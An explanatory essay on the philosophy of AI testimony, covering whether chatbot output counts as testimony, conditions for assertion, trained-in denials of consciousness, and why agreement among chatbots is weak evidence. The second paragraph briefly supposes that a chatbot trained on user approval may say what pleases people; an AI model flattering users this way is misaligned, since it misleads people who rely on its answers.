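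Robert Audi doubts this, because the pupils are relying on someone who will deceive them when her job demands it. Another reply is that the school board, which knows about evolution, is the real source, and Stella only passes on its message. But this concedes that knowledge can reach the pupils through someone who lacks it. Graham's explanation is that communication conveys information, and that a speaker can carry information without believing it. For example, a recorded message from a bank can let a customer know about a suspicious payment, though the machine presumably knows nothing about it.

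If Lackey is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent people from learning from it. But the example works only because the school's rules keep Stella's lesson close to the textbook. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday and got three different wrong dates, nothing connected its answers to the facts. Audi's worry is also more serious for a chatbot trained on users' approval, since its job may require it to say what pleases people.

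Philosophers disagree about whether machine output counts as testimony. Freiman, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that machines are usually not counted as testifiers because human speakers are assumed to be the standard. He has proposed calling machine output "quasi-testimony", a term that *How is "AI testimony" possible?* rejects as unnecessary. *AI assertion* sets two conditions for making an assertion: the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and other people must be able to sanction the speaker. It argues that a model with no training after pretraining fails the first condition. This fits the log loss, which rewards predicting the next sentence of a novel in the same way as predicting the next sentence of an atlas.

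DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, concludes that a model can sometimes be a credible expert without being a credible testifier in the ordinary sense. Ian Edward Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) recommends treating AI as if it were a human testifier when that helps answer a question, without claiming that it is one. For someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, these classifications matter less than what produced the answer.

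*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines statements that models make about themselves. Chatbots usually say no when asked whether they are conscious. Šekrst found that this stock denial was almost absent from the enormous body of text used first in training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Drawing on the philosophy of testimony, she counts such a statement as evidence for what it claims only if its words refer to the thing in question and that thing helps to cause them. A denial that developers put into the examples would be evidence about the developers rather than about whether the model is conscious.

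The condition about causes is also useful for ordinary facts. A model's answer that Australia's capital is Canberra meets the condition, but its description of a fracture doesn't if the model never received a scan.

Even a true answer may leave the user without the reasons for it. Angjelin Hila argues in *The epistemological consequences of llms* (2025) that models pass on knowledge other people have justified but lack reflective knowledge, which includes understanding why a claim is justified. He fears that if people treat a model's answer as justification in itself, fewer of them will be able to catch errors before they spread.

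An article in Communications of the ACM treats a chatbot's answer as a guide to what many people say, which is more useful the more varied those people are. For the same reason, agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems. Five chatbots that give the same answer are not five independent witnesses, because developers trained them on much of the same text. If someone posts that answer online, the next model's training data will contain one more page that agrees, even though nobody else has checked it.
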